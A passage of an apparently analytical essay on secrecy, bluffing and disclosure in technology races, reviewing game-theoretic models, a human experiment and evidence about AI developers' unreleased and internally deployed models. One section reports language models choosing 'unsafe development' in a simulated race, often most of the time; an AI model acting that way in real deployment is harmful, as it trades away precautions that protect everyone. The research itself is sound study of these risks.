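With a licence, both firms use the fast technology, and the product arrives after one year on average instead of 1.7. Both save on costs, which raises their combined payoff by about 1.4 whatever the prize. But the patent also alerts the rival, which can then refuse the licence and fall back, so the finder has to set a fee low enough to leave the rival as well off as if it fell back. Being alerted is worth 0.8 to the rival when the prize is 30 and 2.4 when it is 100. The finder therefore patents for the smaller prize, where this is less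 than the gain from licensing, and conceals for the larger one. In this example, it switches at a prize of 58.

The figures are calculated for the case where a firm that discovered the technology independently can always keep using it after a rival patents it (the prior-use defence). If the defence sometimes fails, secrecy is riskier, because the rival may find the same technology, patent it and stop the first firm from using it. In the example, once the defence succeeds 75 percent of the time or less, there is an equilibrium in which firms patent however large the prize is. Secrecy also has no advantage if the search for the technology takes less than four years on average, because the rival would then keep searching even if it knew about the discovery.

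Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute enmity partly to the size of the prize. If Kim and Poggi are right, rivals also have the most reason to hide breakthroughs in the races they most hate to lose. Kim and Poggi regard the resulting delay as a loss, but their model doesn't include disasters. With a dangerous technology, a slower race could be safer if the firms used the time for precautions.

### How timing changes what silence means

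Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, add the possibility that the first stage of research is impossible to solve. Two firms pay to work on it. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and collect a reward, but then both firms can start on the second stage. In the only symmetric equilibrium, firms disclose early solutions and withhold later ones, and a firm gives up if it has found nothing after long enough.

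A firm that succeeds late knows its rival is close to giving up, so it hides its success and hopes to have the second stage to itself. A firm that succeeds early would have to wait a long time for its rival to give up, and the rival might solve the first stage in the meantime and claim half the reward.

As long as firms disclose every success, a rival's silence is evidence that the project may not be feasible. Suppose the first stage has a 50 percent chance of being solvable and, if it is, each firm solves it at a rate of 0.5 a year. After a year without success, a firm would put the chance that the stage is solvable at 38 percent based on its own failures alone, or 27 percent if its rival has also announced nothing. Once firms start withholding their successes, the rival's silence is weaker evidence, because the rival may already have the solution. A firm can then abandon a project without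 knowing that its rival has already solved the first stage.

*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) examines races in which firms privately improve an invention and must decide when to patent it. The first to file gets the advantage and ends the race. A firm that waits can file a better invention but may lose to its rival. As time passes, the firm worries more about losing, so it will file for a smaller improvement than it would have accepted earlier.

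If the firms can see each other's progress, they file sooner on average. Each knows when the other is close to filing and tries to file first, which makes the other file even earlier. Under secrecy, neither firm knows how close the other is, so the fear of being beaten builds more slowly and both wait longer. Stronger patents can also delay disclosure when research is expensive, because they make waiting for a better invention more worthwhile.

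Secrecy would make this kind of race safer if firms used the extra time to test a product before release. This conclusion differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because firms in their model still have time to respond to what they see. The first filing ends Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, so a firm cannot reward its rival for waiting or punish it for rushing.

### Reasons to reveal progress

A leader may reveal its progress to make a rival quit. Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, explain how publication can do this in a patent race. A patent office compares each application with what is already public, known as prior art. By publishing some of its findings, a leader adds to the prior art and can lower what its rival expects to gain from staying in the race.

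Laggards may publish too. Baker and Mezzetti's *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (2005) shows that publication raises the standard an invention must meet to qualify for a patent, which makes the race longer and gives a laggard more time to catch up. Rivals therefore can't take publication as proof of a lead.

*Showing Off or Laying Low* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2022) models a contest between a newcomer and an established rival whose talent everyone knows. Before the contest, the newcomer can spend resources to demonstrate its talent. In equilibrium, it does so only if it is exceptionally talented. The newcomer gains because its rival then tries less hard, and the rival gains because it no longer wastes effort on a contest it is likely to lose. Revealing capabilities in a lopsided technology race can benefit both sides in the same way.

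Developers also publish to attract money and staff, even though this helps their competitors. Anton and Yao (2004), who study how firms choose which parts of a technology to patent and which to keep secret, quote advice to find a strategy that "balances interest creation with secrecy". Early disclosure can also influence standards and rules. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that the first patented invention may become the industry standard. A developer whose methods are already public may also find it easier to get regulators to adopt them.

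But revealing good news can backfire when the audience already knows something about the sender (Harbaugh and To, 2005). The weakest senders with good news have the most reason to announce it, so an announcement can make the sender look worse. If people already think a developer is strong, a press release about a modest result may suggest that it has nothing better. Harbaugh and To tested their predictions by looking at which academics use titles such as "Dr" and "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course outlines.

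### When looking weak pays

In the game of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can gain a lot by appearing weak. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 again and enmity at 0.5, public information gives the leader a payoff of 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. If the laggard wrongly believes that the leader's capability is only 0.2, it thinks it is ahead by 0.5, which is enough for it to take every precaution. The leader can then take every precaution too and still win. It gets 1, the laggard gets 0.5, and there is no risk of disaster.

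The laggard can deceive the leader in the same way. If the leader believes the laggard's capability is 0.4 or less, the leader will keep full safety. The laggard can then win with a safety level of just under 0.8, for a payoff of almost 0.8 instead of 0.2. The risk of disaster is about 20 percent, compared with 60 percent if both teams know the truth.

Exaggeration works much less well in this game. If the laggard claims that its capability is 0.89 and the leader believes it, the leader prepares for a very close race and lowers its safety level to 0.02. The laggard still loses, and its expected payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.01, because the winner's technology will almost certainly cause a disaster.

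All this assumes that the rival believes what it sees. A rival who understands the game will know that both strong and weak teams gain by looking weak, and that they may only need to stay silent to do so. It will therefore give little weight to a low profile. Denter and colleagues found, in an earlier version of their paper, that talented newcomers may want to pass for less talented ones, or less talented newcomers for talented ones, depending on how the newcomer's likely talent compares with the established rival's.

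States have similar reasons to hide their strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise two models in which states can arm in private before they bargain. In Andrew Kydd's model, states that others see as relatively weak tend to arm secretly to get better terms. In Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori's model, states choose whether to disclose their capabilities, and prefer to keep them private even when this makes war more likely. A state may also hide a new weapons programme because its rivals might attack before the programme shifts the balance of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite James Fearon's 1995 work on the causes of war as a source for this point.

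These models are about how many existing weapons rivals have and how they bargain to divide something. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that such models fit a race for a new technology that could give the winner a sudden, large advantage. Competitors in that kind of race probably have the same motive to hide, but the models do not show how hiding changes the precautions they take.

### When a rival believes a bluff

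A laggard may still want to claim a breakthrough if the leader can respond by leaving the race. Suppose one laggard in five has made a breakthrough, and only the laggard knows whether it has. Continuing is worth 10 to the leader if the laggard has no breakthrough and 2 if it has one, while switching to another project is worth 6 either way. The leader will therefore switch only if it thinks the laggard is more likely than not to have a breakthrough. If the leader switches, a laggard with a breakthrough gains 5 and a laggard without one gains 3.

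If laggards lose nothing by claiming a breakthrough, all of them will claim one. The leader then learns nothing from a claim, so it still puts the chance of a real breakthrough at 20 percent and continues. A laggard that has made a breakthrough gains no more from its claim than a bluffer does, because the leader can't tell their claims apart.

The laggard needs a signal that a bluffer would find too expensive. In an example Milgrom gives from his research with John Roberts, an established firm sets its price below the monopoly level to discourage competitors. A low price is a credible sign of low costs because a firm with high costs would lose more by charging it.

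The laggard in the race could demonstrate its system. Suppose a demonstration lowers the laggard's payoff by 1 if the breakthrough is real, perhaps because it gives away part of the method, and by F if the breakthrough is fake.

| Cost of a fake, F | Laggards without a breakthrough who fake one | Chance that the leader switches after a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None, because nobody gives a demonstration | – |
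| 1 | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 67% |
| 4 | None | 100% |

When F is more than 3, a fake would cost a laggard more than it could gain, so the leader believes every demonstration. When F is between 0.6 and 3, some laggards bluff. If none did, the leader would believe every demonstration and bluffing would be profitable, but if all did, the leader would ignore demonstrations. In equilibrium the bluffing rate is one in four, so half of all demonstrations are genuine and the leader is indifferent between its options. After seeing one, the leader switches with probability F/3, which makes a bluffer's expected gain equal to its cost. When F is below 0.6, the leader would believe demonstrations so rarely that even a laggard with a real breakthrough would not make one.

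Other outcomes are possible when F is between 0.6 and 3. In one, the leader dismisses every demonstration, so laggards have no reason to make one and the leader never sees evidence that its scepticism is wrong. When F is above 3, the leader has no good reason to be sceptical, because no bluffer could profit from faking a demonstration.

A signal can work even when it costs the honest laggard as much as it costs a bluffer, because the honest laggard gains more when the leader switches. If a demonstration cost everyone 4, for example, a laggard with a real breakthrough would still gain a net 1 from it, while a bluffer would lose a net 1.

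Laggards without a breakthrough bluff more often when a breakthrough seems more likely. If 40 percent of laggards had a breakthrough, two thirds of the rest would bluff when F was between 0.6 and 3, up from a quarter. A leader is easiest to fool when a breakthrough is plausible and outsiders cannot check, as with Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. An AI company's announcement falls somewhere between an unsupported claim and a demonstration, depending on how thoroughly outsiders can test the system.

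If the leader cannot or will not leave the race, a successful bluff may endanger everyone, as the false claim of near equality did in the race of 0.9 against 0.7.

### How a disclosure rule changes silence

A disclosure rule may affect even competitors who would have revealed the same things without it. Harbaugh and To find that a sender can benefit when a third party reports its good news, or when the law requires the sender to report it, because the sender no longer looks too eager.

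Requiring tests can matter as much as requiring publication. In the investor example, companies with a strength below one third could stay silent because investors could not distinguish them from the quarter of companies that had no evidence. If every company had to run the same tests and everyone knew it, investors would know that silent companies were withholding results. They would again assume the worst, so almost all companies would publish voluntarily.

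Discouraging disclosure also has drawbacks. Denter and colleagues find that norms against showing off increase competitors' total effort but make the less talented one win more often. In a technology race, more effort may mean more corner-cutting. Serena (2021), in *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types*, concludes that an organiser who wants as much effort as possible should reveal competitors' strength only when both are strong. A regulator who wants a calmer race might do best to conceal their strength in exactly those cases, though Serena does not study safety.

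It is hard to keep capabilities secret in only some cases. Suppose a neutral body, like the one Bostrom suggests, knows both teams' capabilities and reveals them only when this would make the winner safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' game with µ = 1 and enmity 0.5, it would reveal them whenever the weaker team had less than two thirds of the stronger team's capability. If teams that heard nothing behaved as they do under private information, the average risk of disaster would be 34 percent, compared with 56 percent when capabilities are always private and 42 percent when they are always public.

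Teams that hear nothing, however, can work out that the race is close. If the body stays silent whenever the weaker team has at least a fraction r of the stronger one's capability, a silent race has an equilibrium in which a team with capability x and enmity e chooses a safety level of

x(1 − r) / (e + 1 − r)

When r is two thirds, this is 40 percent of the team's capability instead of 67 percent, and the average risk rises from 34 to 40 percent.

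Revealing capabilities would now be safer than silence in some of the races the body had meant to keep secret, those in which the weaker team has between two thirds and four fifths of the stronger team's capability. If the body revealed those as well, silence would imply an even closer race, and teams would cut their precautions again. Unless the body commits to its original cutoff, this continues until only exact ties remain secret. This is unraveling again, except that silence is now a sign of a close race instead of a weak competitor.

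If such a body were already at work and kept to its cutoff, a rule that forced every team to disclose would therefore raise the risk from 40 to 42 percent. Compared with complete secrecy, the same rule would appear to lower the risk from 56 to 42 percent. These figures apply to one µ and one level of enmity, and they assume that the body measures capabilities exactly and that neither team can fool it.

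## Do laggards give up or take more risk?

A competitor that learns it is far behind may give up, or it may cut corners to catch up. Openness about progress makes the race less intense in the first case and more dangerous in the second. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laggard stays careful once the gap is as large as its enmity, but it cannot leave the race and staying in costs it nothing. Economic models of patent races include the cost of staying in, and in them laggards often quit.

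### Why a laggard quits

A competitor that sees a rival ahead may decide that more effort is unlikely to be worthwhile. Economists call this the discouragement effect. The textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* illustrates it with two players who take turns moving towards a finish line. On each turn, a player can stay put at no cost, take one step at a cost of 1 or take two steps at a cost of 4. The first to finish wins a prize worth between 6 and 7, and each player always sees how far the other has to go.

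| Steps left, first mover | Steps left, other player | What happens | Winner's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | The first mover takes two steps at once | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | The first mover takes single steps and the other never moves | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | The first mover takes single steps and the other never moves | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | The first mover takes two steps, then single steps, and the other never moves | 6 |

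In the second row, the laggard could pay 4 to get within one step of the finish, but the leader would then finish on its next turn. The laggard therefore doesn't pay, and the leader no longer needs the expensive double step. Both players slow down when the gap is large enough for them to see and the laggard can't close it.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. Two years later, in *Racing with Uncertainty*, they made research progress depend partly on luck. In that model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows.

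### When a laggard stays in

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows when a small lead is enough to make a rival quit. In its first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience, and research loses money if both firms keep going to the end. The firm that started first is also the first to reach the point where it would break even against an active rival. From then on it will certainly stay in the race, so the other firm would lose money by continuing. Both firms foresee this, so the late starter drops out immediately, however short the head start. It drops out even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, because it can never become the more likely winner.

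A laggard that can jump ahead has a reason to compete, but one that must catch up first may quit. Suppose research has two stages, each with a success rate of 0.5 a year. The first stage costs 1.5 a year, the second costs 3 a year, and the prize is 10. While both firms are in the first stage, each expects to gain 0.5, so both compete. Once one firm finishes that stage, the other would lose 0.5 on average by continuing, so it quits. It would stay if the prize were above 12. A laggard is therefore least likely to be discouraged when the prize is large compared with the cost of research, but a large prize is also one of the sources of enmity.

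Fudenberg and colleagues also consider firms that see each other's research effort only after a delay. A laggard can then catch up before the leader reacts, so it keeps competing. As the delay approaches zero, even the smallest lead again drives the rival out. Quick information thus ends the race early by leaving only one firm in it. It can also end a race early in Fudenberg's much later work with Koh, but in a different way. In a patent race, one firm's haste doesn't endanger anyone else, so these models cannot show whether the remaining firm would use the extra time to take precautions.

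### Contests where strength is private

A laggard can be discouraged only by a lead it knows about. In a simple contest where the laggard doesn't know it is behind, two competitors each spend money, the one that spends more wins, and neither gets its money back. A competitor's strength is how much winning is worth to it, and each strength is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

If each side knows only its own strength v, it spends v²/2 in equilibrium. If both strengths are public, the weaker side stays out with probability 1 − w/s, where w is its own strength and s is its rival's. Otherwise it spends a random amount between 0 and w. The stronger side always spends a random amount in that range.

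| Strengths | Private: stronger, weaker | Private: total | Public: stronger, weaker | Public: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 against 0.8 | 0.41, 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.40, 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 against 0.3 | 0.41, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average over all pairs | 0.17 each | 0.33 | | 0.28 |

When strengths are revealed, spending rises slightly in the close contest and falls sharply in the lopsided one, and average spending falls by a sixth. In the lopsided contest, the weaker side stays out two times in three but spends more when it does compete, so its average spending hardly changes. Nearly all of the drop there comes from the stronger side, which no longer has to guard against an equally strong rival.

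The effect on safety is less certain, because spending in this contest harms only the spender. If competitors instead gain speed by cutting precautions that protect everyone, a lower average could mean a safer race, but a laggard may also be more willing to take risks than to spend money.

### When a laggard gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study hostile states that can use a technology before they understand its risks. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and can see the other's level. In each period, a state may learn more by chance, and then it either waits or tries to use the technology. Its newest version is more likely to win, but an older version that it understands better is less likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, the technology is safe and certain to work.

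Stafford and colleagues find that a large gap can discourage a laggard, as Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) found in their innovation race, but that a moderate gap can have the opposite effect. They compare the competing states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level can hope to win fairly, and those far behind accept defeat, but those slightly behind can win only by cutting corners.

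Suppose the leader is at the second level, the laggard is at the first, and each has a 10 percent chance per period of moving up. The table shows the possible results of a single attempt.

| Attempt | Wins | Causes a disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, older version | 39% | 1% | 60% |
| Leader, newest version | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Laggard, newest version | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Winning is worth 0, a disaster costs both states 1, and losing costs a state an amount equal to its enmity. The leader does best with its older version in both of the cases below.

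| Enmity | Laggard's payoff if it waits | Laggard's payoff if it gambles | Risk of disaster with a gap | Risk once the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.39 | −0.44 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | −0.76 | −0.65 | 24% | 2.3% |

At an enmity of 0.8, the laggard minds losing nearly as much as a disaster, so it accepts a 20 percent chance of disaster for a 20 percent chance of victory. Once it catches up, it can get better results from a version that it understands, so it stops gambling. According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this pattern occurs when the states are highly adversarial and the laggard is nearly as capable as the leader. When they are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable, it waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. At an enmity of 0.4 that rise is negligible. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states wait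 while there is a gap, and the risk works out at about 4 percent, compared with about 9 percent once they are level.

This is the opposite of the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the closest races are the most dangerous. Their race is decided at once, and even a tiny cut in safety can determine the winner. Here the race continues, so evenly matched rivals can each hope to be the first to develop a version that is both powerful and safe.

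But the low risk between level rivals depends on what each expects the other to do. With the same numbers and an enmity of 0.8, there is a second equilibrium in which both level states use their newest version because each expects the other to. The risk is then 32 percent when they are level and 36 percent with a gap, so catching up reduces it very little. Stafford and colleagues compare only the safest equilibria and acknowledge that real rivals may fail to reach them.

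Their main results hold in several variations, including one where a disaster mostly harms the state that caused it and one with more than two states. A three-state race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader. The model doesn't allow a leader to get so far ahead that its rival gives up for good. If it did, they would expect the most corner-cutting just before the laggard gave up.

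States in this model always see each other's level, so the model does not compare secrecy with openness. Stafford and colleagues use "a world without secrets" to mean one in which rivals obtain each other's technology. That could let a reckless laggard catch up and become more careful, or make a harmless laggard capable. It might also push a temporary leader to use its advantage before losing it. A laggard that only learns how far behind it is gains no technology, but it does gain a reason to gamble if the gap is moderate and hostility is strong.

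### What people did in an experiment

Earlier tournament experiments found that people often take more risks when their chance of winning is low, but few experiments resemble a technology race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of paid online participants play rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

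Unsafe development earned a player 1.4 units more per round than safe development, whatever the rival did. The player with the most steps at the end also won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The risk from unsafe development came only at the end, when a winner, but not a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Under the 60 percent maximum, for example, a winner that had chosen unsafe development half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

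Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 338 of them, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, took more risks than those in the other two groups.

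The findings about falling behind come from an exploratory analysis, in which the clearest pattern was imitation. If a player had just chosen safe development, the odds that their next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just made an unsafe choice. Position in the race had a weaker effect. If both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out each player's first choice.

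After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and players who were further ahead were more likely to take risks again. A single estimate of the effect of position across all situations links being ahead to slightly more unsafe choices, but the link is not statistically significant. Part of it arises because unsafe moves put players ahead. The title therefore overstates the evidence that falling behind causes unsafe development.

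The rules also make it hard to observe a laggard gambling or giving up. A player who is sure to lose can choose unsafe development without risk and collect the extra 1.4 units. Nobody can leave the race, and the nearest substitute, playing safe, costs money. At the 90 percent maximum, the best of the four simple strategies that Domingos and Han compared is to open safely and then copy the rival. Against a rival that always chooses unsafe development, this strategy leaves the player permanently half a step behind but free of the setback risk. Falling behind can therefore be a sensible choice, whereas in the model of Stafford and colleagues any disaster also harms the laggard.

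Domingos and Han list several other limits. The race is short and simple, and a setback hurts only the player who took the risks. A player's choices also depend on everything that happened before, so the patterns do not show cause and effect. For the question of openness, the main limit is that both players always saw each other's steps, choices, earnings and accumulated risk. The experiment varied the maximum risk of a setback but not what players could see.

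### How language models played the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* compared the human players with AI language models in the same game. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison ranged from 17 percent (OpenAI's GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Each model varied much less from race to race than people did.

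The effect of a model's position in the race depended on the model and its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took risks more often when it was last (33 percent of the time) than when it was leading (20 percent). When its prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it took them more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). The researchers suspect this is because unsafe choices put players in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about 85 percent of the time in every position unless its prompt described an attitude to risk.

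Some of the language models may not have followed the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. These results are a poor guide to how companies or states would react to falling behind.

### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to run the same race but hide rivals' positions from randomly chosen pairs. For those pairs, the experimenters would also have to withhold rivals' choices and players' own earnings until the end. A player could work out the rival's position from the rival's past choices, and could infer those choices from its own earnings, since an unsafe move earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one.

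In some pairs, one player should also get a random head start, to separate the effect of being behind from the habits that put a player there. Players would need the option to quit, and setbacks would have to hurt both players, as a disaster does in the race models. Varying how much the loser loses would test the role of enmity. If discouragement dominates, laggards who can see the gap will quit more often and leaders will take fewer risks. If Stafford and colleagues are right, players who are moderately behind will take more risks when the loser loses a lot. Comparing the number of setbacks in the hidden and visible races would then show which effect is larger overall.

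Such an experiment would need roughly 360 players in each group to detect a difference of five percentage points in unsafe choices, if players' choices vary as much as they did in the experiment by Domingos and Han. It would need more than that because the two players in a pair influence each other.

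## What AI rivals can see of each other

Race models compare rivals who know everything about each other with rivals who know only their own strength. AI developers are somewhere in between. They know roughly how much money, computing power and staff their competitors have, and they can test the AI models a competitor sells but not the ones it keeps to itself.

### Unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Employees said that both companies were struggling to make these models safe enough to release. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. The article gives no test scores, so a rival could learn from it that the unreleased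 models are more powerful, but not by how much.

Twenty of the people interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gave a clear view on whether developers would release models that can do AI research. Ten expected developers to keep them internal, and four expected a public release. Developers have a reason to hide such models, which could speed up their own research. But interviewees also mentioned pressure to earn money, insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities, all of which could work against secrecy.

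Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, add that developers may hold back a model that speeds up AI research because releasing it would help their competitors. Concern about misuse can also lead developers to hold models back. *Beware delaying public deployment*, which mostly warns against long delays, acknowledges that the best protection against catastrophic misuse might be to keep internal models well ahead of public ones, to give defenders the longest possible head start.

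Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued instead in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that competition had pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them, so their staff no longer learned about new capabilities much earlier than outsiders. If Mills's sources are right, this was no longer true of the strongest models by late 2026.

A rival can test a released model thoroughly without finding out how much of the developer's research it now does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from internally deployed ones, which developers use for privileged tasks such as AI research whether or not the public can use them too. That research determines how quickly the next systems arrive, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that no outside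 observer can scrutinise it. A rival may therefore misjudge how fast a developer is progressing as well as how far ahead or behind it is.

### How long developers hold models back

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model includes a deployment lag, for which they cite a May 2026 METR report on the risks of AI agents that developers use internally. A few cases with known dates give an idea of how long the lag is.

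| Model | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | End of the main training run to release | About 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Time that OpenAI kept it secret | 10 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Start of METR's testing to release | 3 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | First internal use to announcement | 6 weeks |
| Oldest of three Anthropic models still unreleased in November 2026 | End of training to November | At least 3 months |
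| OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model | First public claims to late November 2026 | At least 7 weeks |

The first two figures come from Redwood Research and the next two from Delaney and colleagues, who put GPT-4's internal use at roughly six months. They note that OpenAI may have tested GPT-5 internally for longer than METR did. The periods aren't strictly comparable, since some begin when training ends and others at first use. Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview off general sale after announcing it, because it feared that attackers would use the model to find and exploit software flaws.

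For 2026, a lag of six weeks to four months is a reasonable guess. It is probably on the low side, because the table can't include models that their developers never mention. In the harsher of the two examples from Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing survives a lag of up to about two months. Mythos Preview's six-week lag would fall within that limit, but the older Anthropic model's three-month lag would not.

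### How news of a hidden model gets out

Rivals learned about Mythos from a leak before Anthropic was ready to announce it. Anthropic had been using an early version since 24 February 2026. By 27 March, a default setting in its content management system had exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). They included drafts of an announcement that described a class of model above Anthropic's existing Opus line, "far ahead" of all others in cyber capabilities and very expensive to run. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with selected customers and called it a "step change". Because of the leak, rivals learned of the model about a month after Anthropic began using it, instead of six weeks after.

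Investors took the drafts seriously. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's 'Claude Mythos'* reported that shares in several cybersecurity companies fell by 6 percent or more on 27 March. But the drafts made claims without giving results that others could check, and Anthropic had written them to promote a product.

When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and limited it to about 50 partners, Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way to signal "most powerful". Refusing to sell a strong model costs a company revenue, so the refusal looks like good evidence of strength. It is much weaker evidence if the company lacks the computing power to serve many customers anyway, and the article asked whether the talk of danger was covering for such a shortage. Google was one of the partners, so at least one direct competitor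 could try the model.

Developers have also shown what their unreleased models can do by publishing mathematical results. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described progress by an unreleased version of Claude on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the relevant zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 percent. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself.

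In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Eisenstadt and Metz (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*) that he had verified the work on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks. A rival that judged Anthropic's position from the August post would have been badly out of date by November.

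In September, OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, but it didn't say which ones. In October, it released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI said the average compute used was about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

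A rival still can't calculate a success rate from these figures, since OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, and several manuscripts may come from one problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted that OpenAI withheld the model's name and, reportedly, the prompts. Competitors learned how strong the model was at mathematics and roughly what it cost to use, but very little about how to build one like it.

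Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. A false proof would fail, so these demonstrations are much harder to fake than a press release. But a valid proof does not show how much help the model had. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end of their work, and outsiders have only his word for that.

### How far apart the developers are

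Benchmark scores are the most precise evidence of a competitor's position. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that, by this measure, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States.

| Who trails whom | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Capabilities index since 2023 |
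| Open-weight models behind closed ones | About 3 months | Epoch AI's estimate of October 2025 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 months | Capabilities index, January to May 2026 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | About 7 months | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | 6 to 7 months | Cyber capabilities, October 2026 |
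| One American developer behind the next | "A few months" | Amodei's judgement, November 2026 |

Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run. The figures for them in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag is growing. The uncertainty within a single test is smaller. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* estimates the gap since January at 8 points on the index, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

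All these estimates measure past lags. *How far behind are open models?* explains that researchers can find out how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's best open one, but can't yet know how long open models will take to match today's best closed one. A developer deciding whether it has time for more safety tests would want to know the second, which could be longer than the measured lag if the leaders speed up.

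The estimates also cover only models with enough public test results. Epoch AI warns that leading developers don't always release their best models, so the measured gap between open and closed models is probably too small. The measured gap between countries would also be too small if American developers hold models back longer than Chinese ones do. If the American leader waited three months to release a model and its Chinese rival released at once, a public lag of seven months would mean a real lag of ten. If the Chinese developer waited longer, the real lag would be less than seven months.

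Other evidence is less direct. Rivals can estimate each other's computing power from data centres, which are hard to hide, but a data centre's size doesn't show how much of its capacity went into one model. Job advertisements show what a company wants to work on, and publications show what it is willing to share. Epoch AI's table of models lists training compute, the number of calculations used in training, but gives no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

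### When the delay is as long as the lead

Between American developers, the deployment lag is about as long as the lead. Suppose one developer releases a model, another matches it a month later, and each held its model back for between one and four months, with every length equally likely. The second developer then has a 22 percent chance of having finished first. That chance falls to 6 percent if the gap between releases is two months, and to zero if it is three months or more.

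A seven-month lag between countries leaves no such doubt about who is ahead, because the same range of delays would put the real lag between four and ten months. Rivals can therefore recognise a large gap but can't reliably tell which of two close competitors is in front.

### Copying and theft

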